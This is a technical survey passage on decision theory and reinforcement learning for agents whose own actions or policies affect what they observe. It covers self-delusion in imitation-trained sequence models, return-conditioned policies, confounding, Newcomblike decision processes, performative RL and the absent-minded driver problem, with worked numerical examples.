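Cian Dorr has argued that in a deterministic world, the past would have been different if the present had been different. According to *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on Ahmed's 2014 book, a version of causal decision theory built on such counterfactuals gives the recommendations that Ahmed wants. Ahmed objects that this dependence of the past on the present isn't causal. The objection has some force, because causal decision theorists reject one-boxing on the grounds that only causal dependence should count.

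*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* instead attributes the problem to the standard way of evaluating counterfactuals. It offers two remedies. One is to consider impossible worlds, in which the agent acts differently although the past and the laws are unchanged. The other is to describe the options with expressions that refer to the same thing in every hypothetical situation, so that a question about the theory is about the actual world's laws whichever answer we imagine. Either remedy restores the 95% for "yes". Neither alone helps Alice, because Bet 1 still beats Bet 2 as long as she holds P fixed.

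Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, treats the laws as a kind of predictor. Elga's proof assumes that a causal decision theorist must approach both of his problems by asking what *would* happen if she acted differently, starting from the same probabilities. Fusco rejects this assumption and instead uses the fact that an agent's probabilities can change as the agent nears a decision, which can change the value that causal decision theory gives to each option.

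Ahmed himself thinks an agent should see her choice as one between whole worlds, which differ in their pasts as well as their futures. He adds that the past differences are usually microscopic details that matter to nobody. Alice's bets are unusual because their payoffs depend on those details. The neighbour loses nothing by treating the past as fixed when she decides whether to water the plant.

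## Models that predict the agent's own actions

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent's actions depend only on its history, so the policy's action probabilities cancel when the agent updates its belief. They don't cancel when the actions were recorded from someone who had information missing from the records. A model trained on such records can predict that person's behaviour perfectly and still make mistakes when it acts in their place, because it treats its own actions as if they were based on the missing information.

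### The expert and the imitator

A prize is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and a frog is behind the other. An expert who knows where the prize is plays 1,000 games. The records show which door the expert opened and what was behind it, but not what the expert knew.

| | Games | Prizes | Frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opened the left door | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Expert opened the right door | 500 | 500 | 0 |

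A model trained on these records learns that the expert opens each door half the time and always finds the prize. Suppose the model now plays by doing what it predicts the expert would do. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a door at random, say the left one. There are two ways to work out the probability that the prize is there:

- **Conditioning:** 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1
- **Intervening:** 0.5

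The 1 and the 0 in the first calculation are the probabilities that the expert opens the left door when the prize is on the left and when it is on the right. They don't apply here, because the expert did not make this choice. Over 1,000 games, the imitator will predict 1,000 prizes and find about 500. The action form of the assumption still holds, because the imitator's choice of door never affects where the prize is. The imitator's error is to treat that choice as evidence of where the prize already was.

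In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) used a two-box version of this example to explain "delusions" in sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. They proposed conditioning on observations but treating the model's own past actions as interventions. The model can then learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

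This requires knowing the order of events, because the records would look the same whether the host placed the prize before or after the choice. If the host waited for the choice and then put the prize behind the chosen door, intervening would also give a probability of 1.

The error can grow over repeated choices. In another example, one of five levers pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator that starts without knowing which lever is best pulls lever 3 and wins nothing.

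| | Lever 3 is best | A given other lever is best |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the pull | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 |
| Resulting belief | 33% | 17% |
| Intervening on the pull | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Resulting belief | 8% | 23% |

If the imitator conditions on its own pull, losing makes it more confident in lever 3, because it treats the pull as stronger evidence for the lever than the loss is against it. Each further loss on lever 3 doubles the odds of that lever relative to any other. In one run of 20 pulls, a conditioning imitator pulled the same wrong lever 19 times and won five times. Ortega and colleagues show only three runs of each method. The conditioning imitator settled on a wrong lever in two of its runs, while the intervening imitators made 14 of their last 15 pulls on the best lever.

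The words a language model has already written are its actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. An expert who knew the author might have written that name, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. This problem is smaller when the observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

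### Training away the delusion

Ortega and colleagues proposed letting the learner act during training while an expert, who knows the hidden facts, says what the right action would have been. The learner then tries to match the expert's answer and cannot treat its own action as a clue to those facts. But this method needs an expert to be available. Recorded games aren't enough, because if the learner opens the left door in a game where the expert opened the right one, the record doesn't show what happens next. Another record that begins with the left door won't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. More records therefore don't solve the problem, which Ortega and colleagues considered open in 2021.

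Douglas and colleagues instead trained a model further on the results of its own actions, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five were random, but the experts in the training records always knew all 15. The model learned from these records to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. Further training cut the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18, on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model still lacked the full code, but it had largely stopped predicting that its guesses would work.

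Language agents have since been trained on the results of their own actions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), an agent tries alternatives to the expert's action and learns from the states that follow. The method's stated aim is to get beyond rote imitation, so its success would not show that delusions had been the obstacle.

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar symptom in robots. The robots close the gripper on empty air, carry nothing to the destination and open the gripper there. An imitator that took its own arm movement as evidence of a successful grasp would behave this way, but so might one that ignored its camera.

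### Asking for a lucky result

Around 2021, researchers also began training models to predict an action from the current state and the total reward that eventually followed. To use such a model, one gives it a high total reward and takes the action it predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that this can fail badly when outcomes depend on chance.

In their example, an agent can take 1 point for certain or choose one of two gambles. One gamble pays exactly 1 point half the time but has an average return of −2.5. The other never pays exactly 1. Suppose the records contain 300 plays of each option and we ask for a return of 1. The matching records are all 300 safe plays and 150 lucky gambles, so the model gambles a third of the time. Its expected return is

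2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

The return comes after the gamble is settled, so selecting records with a winning return leaves out the gambles that lost. The model then acts as if the gamble were already won, although asking for a winning return does not change the odds. Ortega and colleagues had earlier made a similar observation that choosing a goal is itself an action, so it is not evidence about the hidden state.

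Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, this method reliably reaches a target if and only if conditioning on the target does not change the probabilities of the environment's moves. This holds for the target "the agent took the safe option" but not for "the agent got 1 point". Their method, ESPER, sorts the records into groups so that a record's group gives no information about how chance events turned out, and then conditions on a group's *average* return. A group of safe plays has an average of 1 and a group of these gambles has an average of −2.5, so conditioning on 1 now selects the safe option.

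They tested it on three tasks in which the best possible expected score was 1:

| | Asking for a return | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Asking a model for success can also make it choose actions based on a wrong prediction of its own later play. In a game by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart on each of three turns. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and a diamond followed by any heart loses. If the recorded players chose at random, those who started with a diamond won only a quarter of the time. A model trained on these records and asked for a win therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then choose diamonds on the next two turns and be certain to win.

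Further training on the model's own games also helps here. If it repeatedly learns from the games it wins, the probability that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches an optimal policy in finite problems that end in a win or a loss, provided the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The same training would also correct the gambling error if a return of 1 counts as a win. The gamble's share would fall from 1/3 to 1/5 and then to 1/9, because each round of play includes new gambles at the true odds.

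### Records with hidden causes

A *confounder* is a hidden variable that affects both an action and its outcome. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that confounders can make an expert's demonstrations differ substantially from what happens when an imitator acts on its own policy.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In the driving records, the light is a sign that the driver has seen a hazard and will probably keep braking, so an imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is on. If it then brakes for any reason, the light comes on and makes it brake again. According to the paper, a hidden cause, here the hazard, can represent both this error and the delusions that Ortega and colleagues describe. The two seem closely related, since an imitator that treated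 its own braking as an intervention would not take the light as a sign of danger.

One way to learn from confounded records without consulting the expert is to use an *instrumental variable*, if one is available. Such a variable affects the recorded state but is unrelated to the hidden cause, so the changes it produces in the state show how the expert responds to the state itself. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) extends this approach to hidden causes that affect several actions in a row.

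Confounding also matters when the agent isn't imitating anyone. *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2016) describes a physician whose decisions depend partly on a patient's mood and wealth. These also affect the patient's health, but the hospital doesn't record them. In the paper's simulation, standard learning algorithms did no better than choosing treatments at random, and the physician did worse.

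Suppose, for example, that half of all patients are in a good mood. These patients have a 20% chance of recovery with the drug and an 80% chance without it. For patients in a bad mood, the figures are reversed. The physician tends to do the wrong thing, giving the drug to patients in a good mood and withholding it from the rest.

| Policy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Follow the physician's inclination | 20% |
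| Always treat, never treat or choose at random | 50% |
| Do the opposite of the physician's inclination | 80% |

Zhang and Bareinboim therefore let a policy use the physician's inclination as well as the recorded state. The inclination is evidence about the patient's mood, but the treatment is still an intervention. Randomising the treatment without first noting the inclination would lose this evidence.

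They distinguish these problems from POMDPs, since a hidden state need not affect the recorded action except through the history. But if the agent also observes the inclination, the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP, just as the kitten problem does when the agent can feel its urge.

### One prior for the agent and its world

Hutter's ideal agent AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only what it will perceive. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter examine a variant, *joint AIXI*, which predicts actions and perceptions together as one sequence. This approach is appealing because a real agent is part of the world, so the same laws should explain its actions and everything else. But each action now changes the weights of the agent's hypotheses, as it does under evidential decision theory's next-action rule. A hypothesis gains weight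 by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts the environment badly.

This can prevent the agent from learning even a trivial environment. Suppose each perception copies the action just taken, which is 0 or 1. AIXI's prior assigns the correct perceptions at least some fixed positive probability, however long the sequence gets. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct perceptions falls towards zero.

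The proof uses action sequences that no computer program can generate, chosen to make the model fail to learn. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. The result also depends on the prior's probabilities adding up to less than 1, which can happen because some programs stop producing output. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the model eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether anything similar holds for random environments is an open problem.

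Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, see more to gain from a joint model. Their agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which includes both an environment and the agent's own policy. After history h and action a, the weight of universe λ becomes

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in that universe and ρ(a | h) is its average over all universes, weighted by the agent's beliefs. If the agent's prior treats its policy and its environment as independent, its actions tell it nothing about the environment, and it plans like an ordinary agent. If not, its own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

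Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. They each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that holds the other's choice fixed gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does. But if it conditions on its own choice and expects the other to match it with probability q, it expects 2q points from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q from defecting. It cooperates when q is above 75%, as q would be if the other agent were an exact copy.

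Meulemans and colleagues use conditioning because it makes this kind of cooperation possible and because today's large prediction models estimate conditional probabilities but don't easily allow interventions. The second reason is one of convenience, and conditioning also led the imitator to expect a prize behind every door. Their agent differs from the imitator in that its prior must give some weight to the true universe, including the true description of the agent itself.

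The imitator could meet this requirement by allowing for the possibility that it is only guessing. Suppose it assigns a probability of 10% to guessing and 90% to choosing like the expert. In the first game, it expects a prize with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. The first frog proves that the imitator is guessing, and from then on it expects a prize half the time. So a suitable prior can correct the delusion, but only after the agent has acted on it for a while.

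Such a prior is hard to construct for agents that predict one another. Adding one agent's policy to the list of policies a second agent considers possible can change the second agent's best policy, and the new best policy may be missing from the first agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal predictor exists that avoids this circularity, but it is an ideal model that cannot be run as a program.

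Even with a suitable prior, the agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only for histories that occur. An agent that always cooperates because it thinks its partner would match a defection may never find out whether that is true. The general result is therefore that each agent's policy becomes nearly optimal *given its own beliefs*. Further conditions are needed for those beliefs to match the true relationship between the agents.

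## Environments that respond to the policy

People often adjust to a policy they know about, like a keeper who reads an agent's policy before he places a tiger. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a company tests two driving styles by having a car choose at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style the car has chosen, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day. Journeys take a little longer on careful days, but there are fewer accidents, so the company decides to make all its cars careful.

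Once these cars are common, other drivers learn that the cars take few risks and begin to cut in front of them. Journeys become much longer, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit. Bell and colleagues cite reports that people already bully timid self-driving cars in this way. The company's experiment correctly measured the effect of careful actions, but it could not measure the effect of a careful policy because the policy throughout the experiment was to choose at random.

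If the drivers learn only by watching the cars, the policy form of the assumption can still hold, because their expectations can be part of the hidden state, which earlier actions change. If they read about the software before they meet a car, the assumption fails because the environment depends directly on the policy.

### Adding the policy to the rules

To model direct dependence, Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*. This is a Markov decision process whose rules take the agent's policy π as a further input:

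- T(s, a, s′, π) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ when the agent's policy is π.
- R(s, a, π) is the expected reward for action a in state s when the agent's policy is π.

The rules cover every action, including those that π never takes. The agent sees the state, and Bell and colleagues leave hidden states to future work. As with the keeper, the action form of the assumption holds, but the policy form can fail.

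Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and smaller prizes. The transparent box contains 5 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the policy but can't foresee how the agent's random choices will turn out. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The expected rewards are then:

- One-boxing: 10p
- Two-boxing: 5 + 10p
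- The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

Two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing for any value of p, but the best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10, while always two-boxing earns 5.

Both can be true because the policy's value depends on p and on the probability e that the opaque box is full. The value is 5 − 5p + 10e, so raising p alone lowers it. But the predictor sets e equal to p, so raising p also raises e, and the agent's expected gain from the opaque box is twice its expected loss from leaving the transparent one.

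In this version, unlike the original problem, conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same answer. Once we know the policy, the action is a random draw from it and gives no further evidence about the box. An evidential decision theorist who already knew her own policy would therefore also rank two-boxing above one-boxing. The ranking here depends on whether the agent evaluates actions or policies.

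How the problem can be modelled also depends on the predictor's abilities. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. Those versions can be modelled as ordinary Markov decision processes. They think their own version is more realistic for computer programs, because programs can choose at least pseudo-randomly and anyone with the source code may know the probabilities.

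### Why Bellman's equation fails

With only one choice to make, the Bellman equation for the best policy reduces to

value of the policy = maxₐ R(a, π).

In Newcomb's problem, the left side is 5 + 5p and the right side is 5 + 10p, so the equation holds only when p = 0, which is the worst policy. For the best policy, p = 1, the left side is 10 and the right side is 15, the reward for two-boxing when one-boxing was predicted. No policy can count on that reward, because the prediction would be different if the agent planned to two-box.

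The conclusion that an agent with perfect memory never needs to randomise fails as well. Bell and colleagues show this with Death in Damascus, a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s. A man in Damascus will die tomorrow if he is in the same city as Death. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided where to go, but he knows the man's policy. If the man stays with probability p, Death chooses Damascus with probability p. Counting survival as 10, staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 10p, so the policy is worth

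p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

A man who is certain to stay or certain to flee gets 0, while one who tosses a coin gets 5, the most any policy can achieve.

### What a learner can settle on

Many learning programs are *value-based*. They estimate how much reward each action leads to in each state, update these estimates from experience, and mostly choose actions with high estimates. An *ε-greedy* learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but tries something else with a small probability ε. A *softmax* learner gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimates. A number called the temperature controls how strongly it favours them. As the temperature falls towards zero, the learner takes the action with the highest estimate almost every time.

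A policy is *ratifiable* if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a policy that is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner becomes greedy in the long run and that its value estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges. The common learning rules satisfy the second assumption if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner never stops exploring and its step sizes are suitable.

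If the policy settles, the environment settles too, and the estimates approach the true values of the actions under that policy. If the policy still took an inferior action with some fixed probability, the learner would estimate that action's value as lower and stop taking it, so the policy would not have settled.

In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. A learner that keeps exploring therefore can't converge to the best policy, which would earn it twice as much. Each time it takes both boxes, it gets 5 more than it would have from the opaque box alone, and it can't tell from any single trial that becoming more inclined to two-box empties the opaque box.

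The term comes from philosophy, where ratificationists distinguish a decision from the act it selects and hold, roughly, that a decision is rational only if the act has the highest expected utility given the decision. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. For a value-based learner, the condition describes the policies that learning can converge to, whether or not those policies are good.

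Ratifiable policies can be good or bad, as a game with two actions shows. The agent plays against an opponent who draws moves from the agent's own policy. Both get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Three policies are ratifiable:

| Ratifiable policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always a | 2 |
| Always b | 1 |
| a with probability 1/3, b with probability 2/3 | 0.67 |

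If the agent chooses a with probability p, its expected reward is 2p² + (1 − p)². This is highest at p = 1 and lowest at p = 1/3, so the three policies include both the best and the worst available.

A learner that stops exploring faces a weaker restriction. The actions it still takes must be equally good, but a better action may exist that it no longer tries. Any policy without randomness meets this restriction, including one-boxing, so a learner could settle on one-boxing if it stopped trying two-boxing early enough, though this would be luck more than good learning. Some optimal policies violate even the weaker restriction. Suppose one action always gives a reward 1 higher than another, but both rewards are reduced by 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the better action. The best policy then sets p at 0.505. It keeps taking the inferior action almost half the time because moving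 far from an even mix greatly reduces both rewards.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy exists in every *continuous* Newcomblike decision process, where small changes to the policy make only small changes to the rules. They expect many real environments to be continuous. Even a predictor with the agent's source code may need to estimate the agent's probabilities by running the code repeatedly, and those estimates change gradually as the policy changes. The proof applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the map from each policy to the policies that would be best in its environment.

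A learner won't necessarily find such a policy, even if one exists. In Death in Damascus, only the coin toss is ratifiable. An ε-greedy learner whose ε shrinks towards zero can't converge to the coin toss, because at any moment its policy takes one of the two actions nearly all the time.

A softmax learner can mix its actions more evenly, but it too fails in what Bell and colleagues call the Repellor Problem. The problem has three actions, arranged in a circle. The expected reward for each action is the probability that the policy gives to the next action in the circle, plus a bonus proportional to the action's own probability. The bonus is available only while all three probabilities are above 1/4.

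The only ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of 1/3. If the learner's probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the expected rewards are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01 with the constants that Bell and colleagues chose. The most common action has the highest expected reward, so the learner takes it even more often and moves further from an even mix. When one of the probabilities falls below 1/4, the bonus disappears. From then on, the best action is the one that comes just before the most common action in the circle, so the action the learner favors keeps changing. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges in this problem if the learner's temperature falls to zero slowly enough for it to keep exploring.

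Their experiments suggest that softmax learners often do better than this. In *Asymmetric Death in Damascus*, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the man flees with probability q, staying is worth 10q and fleeing is worth 10 − 5q. These are equal at q = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best, with a value of about 6.67. Bell and colleagues tested a softmax learner at many cooling speeds, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 choices at each speed. They counted a run as a success if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5, since always fleeing yields only 5. The learner succeeded reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough.

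Convergence seems to fail in *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, where the opponent picks each move with the same probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners don't converge here, and that ε-greedy learners don't even approach fixed proportions of rock, paper and scissors. In five runs with ε at 0.01, the ε-greedy learners kept switching between moves but stayed with each one for longer and longer. Neither conjecture has a proof.

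Convergence would not help the agent in this game. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose each move a third of the time, which has an expected value of (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3. An agent that always played rock would draw every game and get 0. The even mix is the worst policy because it minimizes the chance of a draw.

A learner's long-run action frequencies can differ from its policy at any moment. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner might switch between the cities and spend half its time in each, as the best policy does. But Death responds to the current policy, which at any moment picks one particular city with near certainty, so the learner meets him almost every day and earns close to 0 instead of the best policy's 5.

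Bell and colleagues show which long-run proportions of actions are possible for learners of this kind in problems with one state. All the actions that the learner keeps taking a positive share of the time must be equally good when the policy takes each with certainty. Both cities are worth 0 when chosen with certainty, so the learner may alternate between them. One-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing 5, so it can't alternate between those in fixed proportions. Also, while the learner is committed to one of its actions, some other action must be at least as good, or it would have no reason to switch.

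### Deploying, observing and retraining

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study the same kind of dependence as it appears to a developer who releases a policy, collects data from the changed environment and trains again. A recommender system, for example, can change both who uses it and how they use it. Write V(π′, π) for the value of following policy π′ in the environment that results from deploying π. They define two goals:

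- A policy π is *performatively optimal* if it maximises V(π, π), its value in its own environment.
- A policy π is *performatively stable* if no π′ makes V(π′, π) larger than V(π, π), so a developer who retrained in the resulting environment would have no reason to change it.

Stability is essentially the same as ratifiability. A policy that is ratifiable in every state is stable, and a stable policy is ratifiable in every state it reaches. Mandal and colleagues set the earlier work aside, arguing that its environments respond randomly to the policy and so have no notion of equilibrium. This seems mistaken, since the *probabilities* in a Newcomblike decision process are a fixed function of the policy, and Bell and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in the continuous case.

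Mandal and colleagues show that the stable and optimal policies can differ even with one state. Action a gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and action b gives 1/2 + εθ, where θ is the probability of taking a and ε is a positive number below 1/4. Action b is better whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy is always to take b, which yields 1/2 per step. The optimal policy takes a with probability 1/4 and yields 1/2 + ε/8 per step. This gap is small, at most about 0.03 per step, but in Newcomb's problem the optimal policy yields twice as much as the stable one.

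The obvious method is to find the best policy for the current environment, deploy it, wait for the environment to respond, and repeat. In Newcomb's problem, this method reaches two-boxing after one round and stays there. In Death in Damascus, it sends the man back and forth between the cities forever, unless he starts with the coin toss.

Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment changes at most in proportion to changes in the agent's behaviour, and they add a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. If the penalty is strong enough relative to the environment's sensitivity, repeated retraining converges to the stable policy of the penalised problem. If the sensitivity is low, some choice of penalty also brings that policy close to the optimal policy of the original problem.

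The guarantee can require a penalty so large that the reward would hardly influence the choice of policy. With 10 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and both sensitivities at only 0.001, the theorem requires a penalty weight of about 197,000. The penalty would then be at least 246,000 for any policy, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 10.

Smaller penalties can work in practice. Mandal and colleagues tested a grid in which one agent steers towards a goal and other agents can override its moves. The other agents adjusted to each new policy, and a setting controlled how abruptly they did so. Retraining with a penalty weight of 1 failed to converge when they responded very abruptly. With a smoother response, retraining converged only if the penalty was large enough.

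People usually adjust to a new policy gradually. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) therefore models environments whose current rules depend on their previous rules as well as on the deployed policy. It also introduces a method that trains on data from several deployments together, which suits environments that change slowly.

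### Aiming for the best policy

Retraining can't find the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem because it improves the policy for the current environment and ignores how the environment responds to the policy. The policy's value is 5 − 5p + 10e. With e held fixed, the value changes at a rate of −5 as p increases, so ordinary learning lowers p. When e moves with p, the rate is −5 + 10 = 5, so the learner should raise p.

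*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) estimates the full rate by making small changes to the policy in opposite directions, deploying both versions and comparing how well each does in the environment it produces. In Newcomb's problem, a policy with p = 0.6 earns 8 and one with p = 0.4 earns 7, so the comparison favours more one-boxing, even though two-boxing is the better action in both environments.

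Chen and Huang prove that this method finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, and describe it as the first such result. They assume that the environment responds smoothly, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that the objective includes a bonus for randomness large enough to outweigh the environment's shifts. The policy is therefore nearly optimal for the objective with the bonus, but may not be for the original objective. The method also needs many policy evaluations. Halving the permitted error multiplies their number by about 16, which could be impractical when each evaluation means releasing a new policy and waiting for people to react.

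*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the full rate of change, including the policy's effect on the environment, and builds a learning algorithm on it. According to Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, this method too aims at optimal policies and needs regularity conditions to find them. Another approach is to assign values to whole policies instead of actions, as the agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* do when they one-box.

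### Stability without smoothness

Sensitivity assumptions are hard to check, and they fail when other agents switch abruptly from one best reply to another. Mandal avoids these assumptions by letting the developer draw a policy at random from a mixture before each episode. This differs from using one randomised policy because the environment responds to the policy drawn. In Death in Damascus, drawing "always stay" or "always flee" at random would not help, because Death would know which policy was drawn.

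A mixture of policies is *globally stable* if no single policy would do better on average across the environments that the mixture produces. It is *locally stable* if, to a first approximation, no small change to the policies would help. A globally stable mixture may not exist, but Mandal proves that a simple learning rule always approaches local stability, however abruptly the environment responds. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

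A small case of Mandal's counterexample shows why. An agent must pass two checkpoints by going left or right at each. In one version of the world, left is safe and right is fatal at both checkpoints, and in the other version the reverse is true. The agent always faces the version in which its policy is more likely to fail. If half the policies in the mixture lean very slightly left at both checkpoints and half lean very slightly right, each version occurs half the time and the agent survives about a quarter of the time.

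- Going left at the first checkpoint only, the agent passes it in half the worlds and passes the second half the time, so it still survives a quarter of the time.
- Going left at both, it survives in half the worlds.

The mixture is almost exactly locally stable, because no change at a single checkpoint helps. It is not globally stable, because changing both together doubles the chance of survival. Mandal proves that for every mixture in this environment, some policy would do better by at least a fixed amount. This gain is hypothetical, because an agent that actually adopted "always left" would face the world where left is fatal. No policy can survive more than a quarter of the time in its own environment, so policies close to a coin toss already do about as well as possible.

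Approximate global stability is possible if the transition probabilities stay within a fixed distance of some reference rule, even if they change abruptly within that range. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a range of only 0.01, it allows a remaining gain of 9 out of a maximum total reward of 10. Mandal also proves a lower limit of about 0.01 for learners with limited data, which leaves a wide gap between the guarantee and the lower limit.

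Several agents may also learn at once in an environment that responds to all of them. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) shows that agents who learn separately can converge when a single function tracks what each would gain by changing its policy. Mandal's local result does not require such a function, but local stability does not guarantee global stability, even with two agents in a fixed environment.

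### Are these just games?

A game theorist might object that none of this needs a new kind of decision process, and the objection has some merit. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader (here, the car company) commits to a strategy, and followers (the other drivers) respond to it. The leader's problem is to find what Mandal and colleagues call the performatively optimal policy. Against an opponent who copies it, a policy is ratifiable if and only if the pair forms a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Game theorists have also long known that players who learn from each other's past moves may never settle on stable strategies.

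Bell and colleagues answer that followers in a game choose the response that is best for them, while a Newcomblike environment can respond in any way. Human drivers probably don't reason well about rare events such as crashes, and they act on a simplified idea of how the car behaves. Mandal and colleagues also leave out what the followers want, and add that finding the leader's best strategy is computationally intractable in general when the game has many states.

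The difference can change which policy is best. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a follower who gains only by guessing right. Its best response is to fill the opaque box whenever p, the agent's probability of one-boxing, is above 1/2, instead of filling it with probability p. The agent then earns 10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 5p, so it should one-box only slightly more than half the time. This earns nearly 12.5, compared with 10 for always one-boxing. The same policy would earn only about 7.5 with the predictor that Bell and colleagues describe. If the follower leaves the box empty at exactly 1/2, no policy is best, because the agent can always earn a little more by moving p closer to 1/2.

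## Agents that forget

A predictor that reads an agent's policy can make the past depend on that policy. Forgetting has a similar effect without a predictor. If an agent can't tell an early situation from a late one, its policy must be the same in both, so a different policy for the later situation would also have changed how the agent acted in the earlier one.

In game theory, an agent has *imperfect recall* if it loses information it once had. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, studied an extreme case they called *absentmindedness*, in which an agent can face the same situation twice in one run without knowing whether it has been there before. This can happen even to an agent with a good memory. For example, a driver may picture every junction perfectly and still fail to work out that this one is the 17th. An organisation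 can also be absentminded if it gives all its staff the same simple instruction for situations that come one after another.

### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar plans his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and he knows that when he gets to one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

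If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But he can also randomise. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, and its expected payoff is 4/3.

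Forcing the man to exit at the second junction doesn't change the fact that he drove past the first, and both forms of the assumption hold. But he can no longer choose his policy's entries separately, which backward induction requires. At the second junction, exiting is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1, so by backward induction he should exit there. The same instruction would also make him exit at the first junction.

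### A change of mind at the junction

Suppose the man adopts the best plan and comes to a junction. He reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so the chance that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. Unlike a belief in an ordinary POMDP, this belief depends on his policy, because he reaches the second junction only if he continues at the first.

Piccione and Rubinstein let him reconsider. If he continues with probability r from now on, he expects

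3/5 × (4r − 3r²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3r).

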